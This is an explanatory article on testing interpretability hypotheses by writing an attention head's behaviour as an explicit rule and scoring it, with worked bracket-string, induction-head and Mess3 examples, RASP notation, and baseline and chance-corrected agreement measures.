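# Testing mechanistic hypotheses with hand-coded attention rules

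## Attention heads and why their behaviour can be predicted

Testing hypotheses with hand-coded attention rules is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a trained neural network computes internally. It applies to transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer contains many small components called attention heads, and each head determines which earlier parts of a text the network draws on at each point. A researcher with a hypothesis about what one head does writes it as a short program, runs the program on text that wasn't used to form the hypothesis, and counts how often the program and the head pick the same place.

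### Tokens, layers and the causal mask

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a numbered position, counted here from 0. The model turns every token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a standard layer, attention heads move information between positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. The heads and the MLP both add their output to the existing vectors, so the vector at any layer equals the token's original vector plus everything that earlier layers have added at that position (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Researchers call this running total the residual stream. It allows a head in the second layer to use what a head in the first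 layer added. GPT-2-small, a much-studied older model, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all.

Developers train these models to predict the next token, so no position may use the tokens that follow it. The causal mask enforces this by letting position 5, for example, read only from positions 0 to 5.

### One row of an attention pattern

At every position a head multiplies the residual-stream vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. The position that reads is the query position, $i$. A position it may read from is a key position, $j$. The weight that $i$ gives to $j$ is

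$$A_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})} \quad \text{for } j \le i,$$

and 0 for every later position, where $d$ is the number of entries in a query vector. The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ measures how well query and key match. The exponentials and the division, together known as the softmax, turn these scores into positive weights that sum to 1.

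As an example with invented numbers, we can put a start symbol T in front of the bracket string ([]) and compute the row for the closing square bracket at position 3. The query vector is (2, 1, 0, 2), so $d = 4$ and we divide each score by $\sqrt{d} = 2$.

| Key position | Token | Key vector | Dot product | Score | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | T | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.06 |
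| 1 | ( | (2, 0, 1, 1) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | **0.79** |
| 2 | [ | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 |
| 3 | ] | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 4 | ) | behind the mask | – | – | – | 0 |

The largest weight in the row falls on position 1, the round opening bracket, so position 1 is the row's attention maximum. The head's attention pattern on this string is the whole table of weights, with one row for each of the five query positions.

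### Where a head looks and what it copies

The row determines only where the head looks, not what it does with what it finds there. To produce its output, the head averages the value vectors using the weights in the row (here 79% of the mixture comes from position 1), multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the residual stream at the query position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stresses that these two jobs separate cleanly. Queries and keys form the QK circuit, which determines the source positions, while values and the output matrix form the OV circuit, which determines what moves and what effect it has. Changing the value matrix in the example would therefore leave the table above unchanged.

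"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses a thought experiment to justify studying where a head attends separately from what it copies. The first run of the model records every attention pattern, and the second holds those patterns fixed, which isolates the copying. The same procedure can test a rule causally if a program's pattern replaces the recorded one.

An attention rule is an explicit procedure that takes only the input and names the key position, or set of positions, a head should attend to. It describes the QK half of the head, not the OV half. This limits what a good match can show, because a head can give a position a large weight and still move little information from it. Elhage and colleagues noticed that when nothing in the text fits, heads often attend to a resting position, typically the first token, where the value vector is small. Such a position is usually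 called an attention sink, and a rule can predict it perfectly while explaining very little of what the model does.

### Why a short rule might be enough

Once training has fixed the matrices, a head's attention pattern depends only on the input text. Running the whole model on that text therefore shows where any head attends most. It is uncertain whether a procedure short enough for a person to read can predict this nearly as well.

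One reason to expect that a head's behaviour can be predicted is that many heads concentrate their weight on a few positions. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) cites this as grounds for studying an idealised transformer in which each head reads only from its top-scoring position. Softmax attention approaches that ideal as the gap between the top score and the rest grows. In the example, doubling the query vector doubles every score, which raises the weight on position 1 from 0.79 to 0.97 without changing which position scores highest. A rule that names one position works less well for a head that spreads its weight thinly, because the top score may be only slightly higher than the others and the rule then misses most of what the head reads.

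*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) also provides direct evidence. A language model wrote Python programs that predict attention patterns from the text alone. The best program for each head overlapped with the real pattern by 69% on average in GPT-2 and by 79% in the larger Llama-3B. Some of that overlap is easy to achieve, because a substantial share of GPT-2's heads attend mainly to the first token. Still, the averages are hard to reconcile with the view that attention patterns are mostly unreadable.

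### A claim too loose to fail

A mechanistic hypothesis is a claim about which components of a network produce a behaviour, what each one computes, and how the results pass between them. "This head finds the matching bracket" sounds like such a claim. In the string ([]), the closing square bracket matches the opening one at position 2, so most readers would expect the head to put its attention weight there.

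In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) instead expected attention to go to the last bracket still open, here the round one at position 1. They trained small transformers on Dyck languages, the sets of correctly balanced bracket strings, to predict which brackets may come next. The last open bracket matters for this task because it determines which closing bracket is legal next, while the partner no longer matters once it has been closed. The invented row above fits their version.

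Both versions could pass under the name "finds the matching bracket", yet they disagree at every single closing bracket, since a partner stops being open at the moment its closing bracket arrives. A head that follows one version perfectly scores zero on the other at those positions. Someone armed with only the English sentence and a heat map of the weights could declare success either way. The sentence is also silent about opening brackets, which have no partner yet, and about the final bracket of a string, after which nothing remains open. (In one network that Ebrahimi and colleagues display, the final bracket attends to the start symbol.)

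*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) gives a rule based on bracket depth. The depth at a position is the number of brackets opened so far minus the number closed. The head should attend to the latest opening bracket whose depth equals the depth at the query position. In ([]), the depths are 1, 2, 1, 0, so from the square closing bracket, at depth 1, the head should attend to the round opening bracket, also at depth 1. This prediction is specific enough to be proved wrong by checking where the head attends.

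Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability claims in general should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They repeat Leavitt and Morcos's older complaint that attention heat maps often build intuition without committing anyone to a testable claim. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) adds that researchers must set a numerical threshold before the analysis, which writing down a rule does not do by itself. Without that threshold, a sceptical reader cannot tell a discovered mechanism from a story fitted to noise.

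### The induction head

The standard example in this field is the induction head, which continues patterns that have already occurred in the text. If "a b" appeared earlier and the current token is "a", an induction head makes "b" more likely as the next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by two properties that it exhibits on repeated sequences of random tokens. The first is prefix matching, which means that the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The second is copying, which means that the head's output raises the model's score for the token it attends to.

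The mechanism takes two heads in different layers. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, trace it on the sequence "a b c a b", with positions 0 to 4:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head looks one step back from every position and adds a record of the token it finds there to the residual stream. Position 2 now carries two facts: its own token is "c", and "b" came just before.
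2. In a later layer, the induction head forms its keys from the second of those facts. The query at position 4 amounts to "preceded by b", which matches the key at position 2.
3. The head attends to position 2 and copies "c" forward as the prediction.

So the mechanism implies that the head should attend to the token right after the earlier occurrence of the current token. When there is no earlier occurrence, as at positions 0 to 2 here, Elhage and colleagues found that the head attends to the first token and does nothing.

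This account also implies that a model with a single attention layer should fail, because its keys cannot contain anything about the preceding token. Olsson and colleagues never saw induction heads form in ordinary one-layer models. When they altered the architecture so that each key could mix in the key from one position back, one-layer models did acquire the improvement in prediction from context that normally accompanies induction heads. This is a rather good test because the change supplies the missing information about the preceding token and little else. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) reports the same arrangement on a synthetic task, with previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, and also reports that single-layer models fail.

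Fittschen and colleagues tested the link between an induction head and the two previous-token heads that feed it. The induction head placed an average of 0.70 of its attention weight on the predicted position, and disabling the previous-token heads cut this to 0.01. The researchers also wrote the circuit by hand into the weights of an untrained model, whose induction heads then scored between 0.74 and 0.81.

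An induction head must both attend to the right position and copy the token it finds there, and some heads do only one of these. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) scored all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on prefix matching and copying, and counted a head as an induction head if it exceeded the 95th percentile on both. By construction, about 51 heads exceed each threshold, but only seven exceeded both. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) similarly found that, in searching for the training examples that produce induction heads, a score based on the attention pattern alone did worse than one that included copying.

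Even the attention half of induction has no single agreed definition. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses "induction score" for attention to the earlier occurrence of the current token, and counts attention to the token after it (the answer position) separately. For the final "b" in "a b c a b", the score measures attention to the earlier "b" (position 1, counting from 0) rather than to "c" (position 2). Comparing induction scores across papers therefore requires checking which position each score uses.

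### The method in outline

The procedure has five steps.

1. Propose a hypothesis, from the attention patterns of a trained head or from theory about how the task could be solved.
2. Code it as a rule that names a position for each query position, using the input alone.
3. Score the rule on fresh inputs against the head's attention maximum, beside a trivial baseline such as "attend to the previous token".
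4. Substitute the rule's pattern for the head's own pattern inside the model, and measure how far the model's output changes.
5. Repeat the scoring on other training runs and on other kinds of input.

Hayes and colleagues automated the first four steps, using a language model for the proposing and coding. The fifth step is the easiest for researchers to skip.

Training starts from random weights and takes the data in a random order. A seed is the number that fixes these random choices, so the same seed should reproduce a run and a new seed gives a new trained model. In the experiments of Fittschen and colleagues, the seed also affects the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. They trained one model three times with different seeds, but started everything except the token-specific parts from the same random weights. Twelve different heads qualified as induction heads, each in only one run.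 *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that previous-token heads in the Pythia family of models tend to appear around training step 1,000 across seeds, but that their locations vary considerably.

The claim that head 8 in layer 5 is an induction head applies to a single trained model and will probably be false of a model trained from a new seed. Training from new seeds is the way to test the broader claim that models of this design develop some head that follows the induction rule. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) therefore compare runs by looking for each head's best match in the new model instead of assuming that it has kept its place. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of the best match was close to 1 in the first layer and fell to about 0.70 in the middle layers.

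Inputs are in-distribution if they resemble the training data and out-of-distribution if they differ from it systematically. The induction rule holds up on random repeated tokens, which are far out of distribution for a language model, and this is much of why people trust it. But when a sequence of distinct tokens repeats exactly once, every token in the second half has only one earlier occurrence, so "go to the most recent occurrence" and "go to the first occurrence" pick the same position. Telling these two rules apart requires text in which a token has already appeared at least twice.

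## Writing a hypothesis as an explicit attention rule

In code, an attention rule is a function of the tokens and a query position `i`. The function takes a few lines, and most of the work is deciding details that the English version of the hypothesis left unspecified.

### From fixed positions to computed matches

The simplest rules don't depend on which tokens the text contains. A fixed-offset rule makes every position attend to the position a set distance before it, and a fixed-position rule makes every position attend to the same one.

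```
previous_token(i):  return max(i - 1, 0)
first_token(i):     return 0
```

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), a theoretical study of how previous-token heads form during training, writes the first rule as a target matrix with a 1 wherever the key position is one before the query position and a 0 everywhere else. The second rule describes a head that always attends to an attention sink. Position 0 has no previous token, so even `previous_token` requires a decision that the English description leaves out. The `max` makes position 0 attend to itself, the only position the causal mask allows.

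Other rules compare the query position with each candidate and keep the candidates that match.

```
latest(matches):  return the last match, or 0 if there is none

same_token(i):    return latest(j < i  where tokens[j] == tokens[i])
same_depth(i):    return latest(j <= i where tokens[j] is an opening bracket
                                and depth(j) == depth(i))
induction(i):     return latest(1 <= j <= i where tokens[j-1] == tokens[i])
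```

`same_token` finds the previous occurrence of the current token. `same_depth`, the bracket rule from the previous section, matches on a property that no single token determines, so the program has to count opening and closing brackets from the start of the text. `induction` compares the current token with the token *before* each candidate.

These three rules are about equally easy to write in Python, but a transformer needs more layers for some than for others. A head in the first layer has access only to each position's own token and position number, which is enough for `previous_token`, `first_token` and `same_token`. An earlier layer has to supply the depth at a position. It also has to supply the identity of the preceding token, which is why ordinary one-layer models lack induction heads.

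### RASP as a notation for rules

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a small programming language that makes such dependencies visible. RASP contains only operations that a transformer could carry out. A program starts from two sequences, `tokens` and `indices` (the position numbers). It can change the value at each position separately, as a transformer's MLP does. To move information between positions, it must use `select` followed by `aggregate`, which together correspond to an attention head.

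`select` takes a sequence of key values, a sequence of query values and a condition. It checks the condition for every pair and fills in a selection matrix with one row per query position. For example, `select(indices, indices, <)` marks every key position that comes strictly before the query position. `aggregate` then takes a third sequence and averages its values over the marked positions in each row. Weiss and colleagues apply this selector to the input "hey" and aggregate the values 1, 2 and 3:

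| Query position | Key 0 (h) | Key 1 (e) | Key 2 (y) | Output of `aggregate` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (h) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (e) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 (y) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |

The selection matrix is the attention rule and `aggregate` does the copying, so the notation separates the same two jobs as the QK and OV circuits. The last row marks two positions, and `aggregate` returns their average. The first row marks nothing, so RASP substitutes 0. A real head can't leave a row empty, because the weights in each row must sum to 1. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, ran into this problem when they built a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer. Their compiler requires a start token at the beginning of every input, and the weight of an otherwise empty row goes to that token.

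The five rules look like this in RASP:

```
previous_token = select(indices, indices - 1, ==)
first_token    = select(indices, 0, ==)
same_token     = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
same_depth     = select(depth, depth, ==) and select(is_opening, True, ==)

preceding      = aggregate(previous_token, tokens)
induction      = select(preceding, tokens, ==)
```

The induction rule takes two lines because its `select` uses the output of an earlier `aggregate`. Each line corresponds to one head of the induction circuit, and the lines are in the same order as the heads' layers.

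`depth` also needs an `aggregate` of its own. In the bracket program of Weiss and colleagues, each position averages over all tokens up to and including itself to get the fraction that are opening brackets and the fraction that are closing brackets. Subtracting the second fraction from the first gives the depth divided by the number of tokens read so far. This is enough to check whether a string balances, because the check depends only on the sign of the difference and whether it reaches zero. For `same_depth`, the program has to multiply the difference by the number of tokens read before it can compare positions. For example, in the string ([]) with a start symbol T in front, the depth is 1 at positions 1 and 3, but the differences there are 1/2 and 1/4.

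RASP has no direct way to express `latest`. A `select` evaluates each pair of positions in isolation, but whether position 2 is the latest match depends on what comes after it. Lindner and colleagues solved a similar problem, sorting numbers that contained duplicates, by adding a small multiple of the position number to each key. A trained head could do the same thing. Suppose a match adds 1 to a position's score and every position also gets 0.01 times its own number. The latest match then scores highest unless a non-matching token comes more than 100 positions after it.

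Weiss and colleagues modelled transformers without a causal mask, so `same_token` as written above also marks the current position and any later copies of the token. Anyone who borrows a RASP rule for a language model has to exclude those positions explicitly.

### Seven brackets

Bracket strings are often used to test attention rules because the right answer is always known and the vocabulary is tiny. The Dyck languages from the previous section are sets of balanced strings. A string is balanced exactly when it is empty, is a balanced string wrapped in a matching pair of brackets, or is two balanced strings joined end to end. Dyck-1 has one type of bracket and Dyck-3 has three.

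Checking a Dyck-1 string, which has only one type of bracket, just requires a running count. With two or more types, a reader also has to know which type is waiting to be closed. The string ([)] has the right number of each bracket, but it isn't in Dyck-2. It is in Shuffle-Dyck, a looser language in which each type only has to balance on its own. The RASP program that Weiss and colleagues give for Shuffle-Dyck with two types compiles to two layers and three heads, none of which matches a particular bracket with its partner. So a transformer can do well on some bracket tasks without any head that matches brackets.

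A rule might be to attend to the most recent unmatched opening bracket, counting the current token. A program can implement this rule with a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at its end.

```
stack = [0]                        # position 0 holds the start symbol T
for each position i:
    if tokens[i] opens a bracket:   add i to the stack
    if tokens[i] closes a bracket:  remove the last item
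    choice[i] = last item on the stack
```

The table below shows the rule's output on ([]{()} with T in front. Adding a round closing bracket would complete the Dyck-3 string. The last column shows the output when the rule omits the words "counting the current token" and so uses the stack from one step earlier.

| Position | Token | Still open after this token | Rule's choice | Choice without the current token |
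|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| 2 | [ | 1, 2 | **2** | 1 |
| 3 | ] | 1 | **1** | 2 |
| 4 | { | 1, 4 | **4** | 1 |
| 5 | ( | 1, 4, 5 | **5** | 4 |
| 6 | ) | 1, 4 | **4** | 5 |
| 7 | } | 1 | **1** | 4 |

The rule predicts positions 1, 2, 1, 4, 5, 4, 1. The variant in the last column disagrees with it at all seven positions, and would do so at every position in any other string, because every bracket opens or closes something and so changes which bracket was opened last. At closing brackets, the variant picks the partner. The rule and the variant are the two readings of "finds the matching bracket" from the previous section, and they differ in whether the program updates the stack before or after it chooses a position.

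`same_depth` makes the same predictions as the stack program here. The depths are 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, and the latest opening bracket at the current depth is always the last one still open. This holds for the beginning of any Dyck string, so valid strings can't show whether a head follows depth or tracks each bracket type separately. To distinguish the two, a researcher needs strings that break the rules of the language. At the third bracket of `([)]`, `same_depth` picks the round opening bracket at position 1, while a program that tracks each type separately treats that bracket as closed and picks the square one at position 2.

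`same_depth` is also a more plausible account of the mechanism than the stack program, since a transformer can count in one layer and compare in the next. The stack program loops over the tokens, and each step depends on the one before. RASP leaves out such loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Perfect agreement with the stack program would therefore be good evidence about where the head looks, but not that the model keeps a stack.

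### What the English leaves open

In the seven-bracket string, the opening brackets at positions 2 and 4 both have depth 2, so for the query at position 6, the rule "attend to the opening bracket at your depth" matches both. The helper `latest` breaks the tie by choosing position 4, while `earliest` would choose position 2. RASP's `selector_width` operation can find such cases by counting the marked positions in each row. Applied to `same_token` on "hello", it returns 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, so the rule is ambiguous at both l's. A count of 0 would mean that nothing matches.

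A researcher has to decide what a rule does when nothing matches. If the missing closing bracket arrives at position 8, no bracket remains open, and the stack program falls back on the start symbol. It could instead make no prediction there, and the researcher would leave the position out of the score. The choice can affect the score. On "a b c a b", an induction head finds no match at the first three positions and attends to the first token, so the trivial rule `first_token` is also right there. A researcher who includes those positions gives the induction rule credit for predicting an attention sink. The researcher also has to decide how to handle malformed input. On a string that starts with a closing bracket, the stack program removes the start symbol and then has nothing left to return.

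Some heads don't have a single target. The counting heads in the RASP bracket program attend equally to every position so far, so in a trained version of such a head, which position gets the most attention would be close to arbitrary. A rule for such a head should return a set of positions, and the natural measure is the total attention on that set. But this measure favors larger sets, since the set of all permitted positions captures 100% of any head's attention.

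A rule must also specify which query positions it applies to. The stack rule sends each opening bracket to itself, so it matches "attend to yourself" at four of the seven positions in the table and differs only at the three closing brackets. A researcher who thinks the head's job is to find an earlier bracket should score only the closing brackets, and should decide this before seeing which choice gives the better score.

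A hypothesis that some head follows the rule leaves 144 candidates in GPT-2-small. The best match among that many will look good partly by luck, so it makes sense to choose the head on one batch of text and score it on another. A rule that needs an earlier layer's result can't describe a head in the first layer, which narrows the search. Two heads may also each carry out part of the rule, so that no single head follows it.

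### Theory first or attention maps first

Researchers often start by looking at attention patterns, and they have good tools for it. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an interactive tool that Anthropic built for investigating the attention heads of large language models. A rule that someone writes after browsing a head's behaviour will fit the examples they browsed, and they will probably have chosen how it handles ties and missing matches to suit those examples. The rule may still be right, but only text the researcher hadn't seen when writing it counts as evidence.

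Researchers can instead derive the rule from the task and the architecture before looking at the head's attention patterns. A match is then stronger evidence, because the rule was not fitted to the head. A mismatch is harder to interpret, since the theory may correctly describe one good solution while the model has learned another.

In practice, researchers often combine the two routes. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied small transformers trained on Mess3, a hidden Markov model with three states and three tokens. A hidden Markov model moves randomly between states an observer can't see and emits a visible token at each step. At each step, Mess3 moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$ and stays put with probability $1-2x$. To predict the next token well, the transformer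 has to estimate the current state from past tokens.

Older tokens are worth less, and the amount follows from the process itself. The probability that the process is in the same state as it was $n$ steps ago is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\lambda^n, \qquad \lambda = 1 - 3x.$$

Chance alone would give a third, so the useful information shrinks by a factor of $\lambda$ with every step. This $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of the transition matrix. An attention head that weights past tokens by their usefulness should therefore give a token $n$ steps back a weight proportional to $\lambda^n$. With $x = 0.15$, $\lambda$ is 0.55, and the trained transformer's attention decayed at about this rate, almost regardless of which tokens the text contained.

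Piotrowski and colleagues say they noticed the decay in the trained model first and derived its exact form afterwards. The derivation was useful because it had further implications. When $x$ is above 1/3, $\lambda$ is negative, and the contribution of a past token should switch sign with each step of distance. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head can't produce this pattern, and models with a single head did perform worse in this case. With a second head, the model reached the predicted solution, in which one head handles the even distances and the other the odd ones. Neither head alone follows the rule $\lambda^n$, but their combined output does.

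Adam Shai, one of the paper's authors, went a step further and published a prediction before running the experiment. Writing for Simplex, a research group at the Astera Institute, he proposed to train transformers on two independent Mess3 processes at once, with each token encoding one symbol from each process. He predicted both how many heads the transformer would need and how attention would decay with the distance $n$:

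| Eigenvalues of the two processes | Heads needed | Predicted attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 1 | $0.7^n$ |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 2 | $0.7^n$ in one head, $0.3^n$ in the other |
| 0.7 and −0.3 | 3 | $0.7^n$ in one head, $0.3^n$ split between two others |
| 0.7 and −0.7 | 2 | $0.7^n$ in a head that both processes share, with the second process's odd distances in the other head |

The attention rule $0.7^n$ is unusually demanding because it predicts a whole row of weights. Attention weights sum to 1, but the powers of 0.7 in a long row sum to about 3.3, so the rule has to be read as predicting that each step further back multiplies the weight by 0.7. Checking only where attention is largest would leave most of this prediction untested. Both $0.7^n$ and $0.3^n$ are largest at the nearest position, so a score based on the maximum couldn't distinguish the first two rows of the table.

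The fourth prediction uses an eigenvalue of −0.7, which is impossible for a Mess3 process. Since $x$ can't exceed 1/2, the eigenvalue can't fall below −0.5. A value of −0.7 would require the process to stay in its current state with a probability of about −0.13. Eigenvalues such as 0.4 and −0.4 would test the same idea.

Simplex doesn't appear to have published the outcome. In July 2025, Simplex reported that the theory's predictions about attention patterns had held up, but it was referring to the original experiments with one process. In the closest later work, *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five processes at once, three of them Mess3. They tested whether the residual stream tracks the five processes separately, which takes 10 dimensions, or as one joint system, which takes 242. In the trained model, 11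 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation. This supports one assumption behind the prediction, that a transformer can keep independent processes apart. But the experiment didn't measure how each head's attention decays or how many heads the task needs, so the prediction of $0.7^n$ for two processes remains open.

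## Scoring a rule against the attention maximum

To score a rule, a researcher counts how often it names the head's attention maximum. Let $r(i)$ be the rule's choice at query position $i$, and $a(i)$ the key position with the largest weight in row $i$ of the attention pattern. Over a set $Q$ of query positions, gathered from all the test texts, the agreement rate is

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i \in Q} \mathbf{1}[\,r(i) = a(i)\,],$$

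where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two positions are the same and 0 otherwise. For a rule that returns a set of positions $R(i)$, the condition becomes $a(i) \in R(i)$, so the rule is right if the maximum falls anywhere in the set.

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) applied this kind of count to BERT, an early language model that reads text in both directions and has 144 heads. For each word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction and checked it against grammatical annotations. BERT splits some words into several tokens, so they first added up the weights on each word's tokens. This can change which word receives the most attention, since a word whose two tokens receive 0.3 each beats a one-token word that receives 0.4.

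They also scored a set-valued rule. A pronoun may refer back to several earlier mentions of the same person, so they counted the head as right if its attention maximum fell on any of them. One head was right for 65% of all mentions, compared with 27% for always picking the nearest other mention.

A rule is easier to satisfy when it accepts more tokens. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) found a head in a translation model that points to rare words. In sentences with at least one fairly rare token, the head's attention maximum fell on the rarest token 66% of the time, and on one of the two rarest 83% of the time. Some of that increase would occur for any head, because the second rule accepts either of two tokens.

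### Six right out of seven

Suppose we run a head on the seven-bracket string from the previous section, with the start symbol T at position 0. The head follows the rule "attend to the last bracket still open" everywhere except at the last bracket, where it attends most to position 4.

| Position | Token | Rule | Head's maximum | "Attend to yourself" | Chance of a random hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
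| 1 | ( | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | [ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | ] | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | { | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1/4 |
| 5 | ( | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1/5 |
| 6 | ) | 4 | 4 | 6 | 1/6 |
| 7 | } | 1 | **4** | 7 | 1/7 |

The agreement rate is 6/7, or 86%. But the baseline rule "attend to yourself" already gets 4/7, or 57%. Picking one of the brackets so far at random gets 37% on average, the mean of the last column. (This assumes that the start symbol isn't a candidate. If it is, the chance level falls to 25%.)

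The rule and the baseline differ only at the three closing brackets, where the rule scores 2/3 and the baseline scores 0. These three positions are a very small sample, and they provide the only evidence that the head does more than attend from each token to itself.

The rule's one miss fits the other reading of "finds the matching bracket", which predicts position 4, the partner of the final bracket. At the closing brackets, the positions that matter, the rule scores 2/3 and the partner rule scores 1/3. One more miss of this kind would put the partner rule ahead there, so the 86% is weaker support for the rule than it looked.

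An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without the score of the best trivial rule, the chance level, and the score on the discriminating positions, where the rule and the trivial rule disagree. The chance level matters less as texts get longer. With 1,000 positions to score, a random choice among the current and earlier positions is right less than 1% of the time. A good trivial rule's score doesn't fall as texts get longer. Half the brackets in any complete balanced string are opening brackets, so "attend to yourself" scores 50% against a head that follows the rule perfectly, however long the string is.

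Rules with a fallback need the same check. If an induction head attends most to the first token at 900 of 1,000 positions, an induction rule that falls back to the first token scores 90% even if it's wrong at the other 100. The `first_token` baseline also scores 90%, and the rule's failure shows up at the discriminating positions, where its predictions differ from the baseline's.

### Baselines for real heads

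For each grammatical relation, Clark and colleagues compared the best BERT head with the best fixed offset, such as "the word to the right". A head that always attended to the word at that offset would have the same accuracy as this baseline. The last column below shows the best head's improvement over the baseline as a fraction of the improvement needed for a perfect score.

| Relation | Best head | Best fixed offset | Share of the gap covered |
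|---|---|---|---|
| Verb of a subordinate clause and the verb that governs it | 48.8% | 12.4% | 42% |
| Adverb and the word it modifies | 48.8% | 40.2% | 14% |
| Noun that modifies another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% | 1% |
| Determiner and its noun ("the", "cat") | 94.3% | 51.7% | 88% |
| Particle and its verb ("give", "up") | 99.1% | 91.4% | 90% |

The first two heads have identical accuracy, but the evidence for the first is much better. The noun-modifier head has a respectable 70% and almost no advantage over always looking one word to the right. (Each of these heads is the best of 144, which flatters all of them somewhat.)

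There is some disagreement about how to express the advantage. Voita and colleagues called a head syntactic only if its accuracy was at least 10% above that of the most common offset. A fixed margin is easy to state, but no head could meet this one for the particle relation, where the baseline is already 91.4%. The share of the gap covered avoids this problem, but it becomes unstable when the gap is small, since a few annotation errors could account for much of the remaining 8.6 points.

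### Correcting for chance

A chance-corrected score applies the same calculation with the chance level $c$ as the baseline:

$$\text{corrected} = \frac{\text{agreement} - c}{1 - c}, \qquad c = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i \in Q}\frac{|R(i)|}{n_i}.$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of candidates at query position $i$, and $|R(i)|$ is the number of positions the rule selects, which is 1 for a single-position rule. A score of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. In the bracket example, the corrected score is (0.857 − 0.370)/(1 − 0.370), or about 0.77. A rule that selects half the candidates has a chance level of 0.5, so the correction removes the advantage of selecting many positions.

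The corrected score is also unaffected by positions where the rule can't be wrong. At position 1 there is only one bracket to choose, so every rule chooses correctly. Dropping that position changes the agreement rate from 6/7 to 5/6 and the chance level from 0.37 to 0.27, but the corrected score stays at 0.77. Researchers who report uncorrected averages have to exclude such positions by hand. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) measures attention to the first token using only the second half of each text, because early positions attend to the first token partly because they have few other tokens to attend to.

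Correcting for chance doesn't replace comparison with a serious baseline, and the corrected score of 0.77 is still generous. Using "attend to yourself" instead of chance in the formula gives (0.857 − 0.571)/(1 − 0.571) = 0.67. This equals the rule's score on the three positions where its choice differs from the baseline's, because both are right at all the others.

### What the maximum leaves out

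Suppose a rule predicts that a head attends most to the first of three positions. A row with weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 counts as one agreement, and so does a row with weights 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. In the second row, the head puts about two thirds of its attention on the other two positions, and a tiny change in the attention scores could change which position has the largest weight.

A simple safeguard is to report how large the maximum usually is. Voita and colleagues call the average maximum weight a head's confidence. They labelled a head positional if its maximum fell on the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time. Every head that met this criterion had a confidence above 0.8. But a head with low confidence can still be important. The rare-word head had low confidence, but they estimated that it contributed more to the model's predictions than any other head in its layer.

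The maximum also hides competition between keys. The softmax divides a fixed total of 1 among all positions, so the weight on one key depends on what else is in the text. Suppose the key that the rule names has a score of 2 and every competing key has a score of 1:

| Competing keys | Weight on the rule's key | Is it the maximum? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | yes |
| 5 | 0.35 | yes |
| 20 | 0.12 | yes |

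The agreement rate is 100% throughout. Meanwhile the head's output changes from mostly the right token to mostly everything else.

Attention weight outside the maximum can be enough to make a model fail. In the small bracket models of *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, the largest weight usually went to the right bracket when the model predicted the right closing bracket. On strings nested more deeply than the training data, the largest weight could still go to the right bracket while more weight leaked to other brackets, and the model then predicted the wrong closing bracket.

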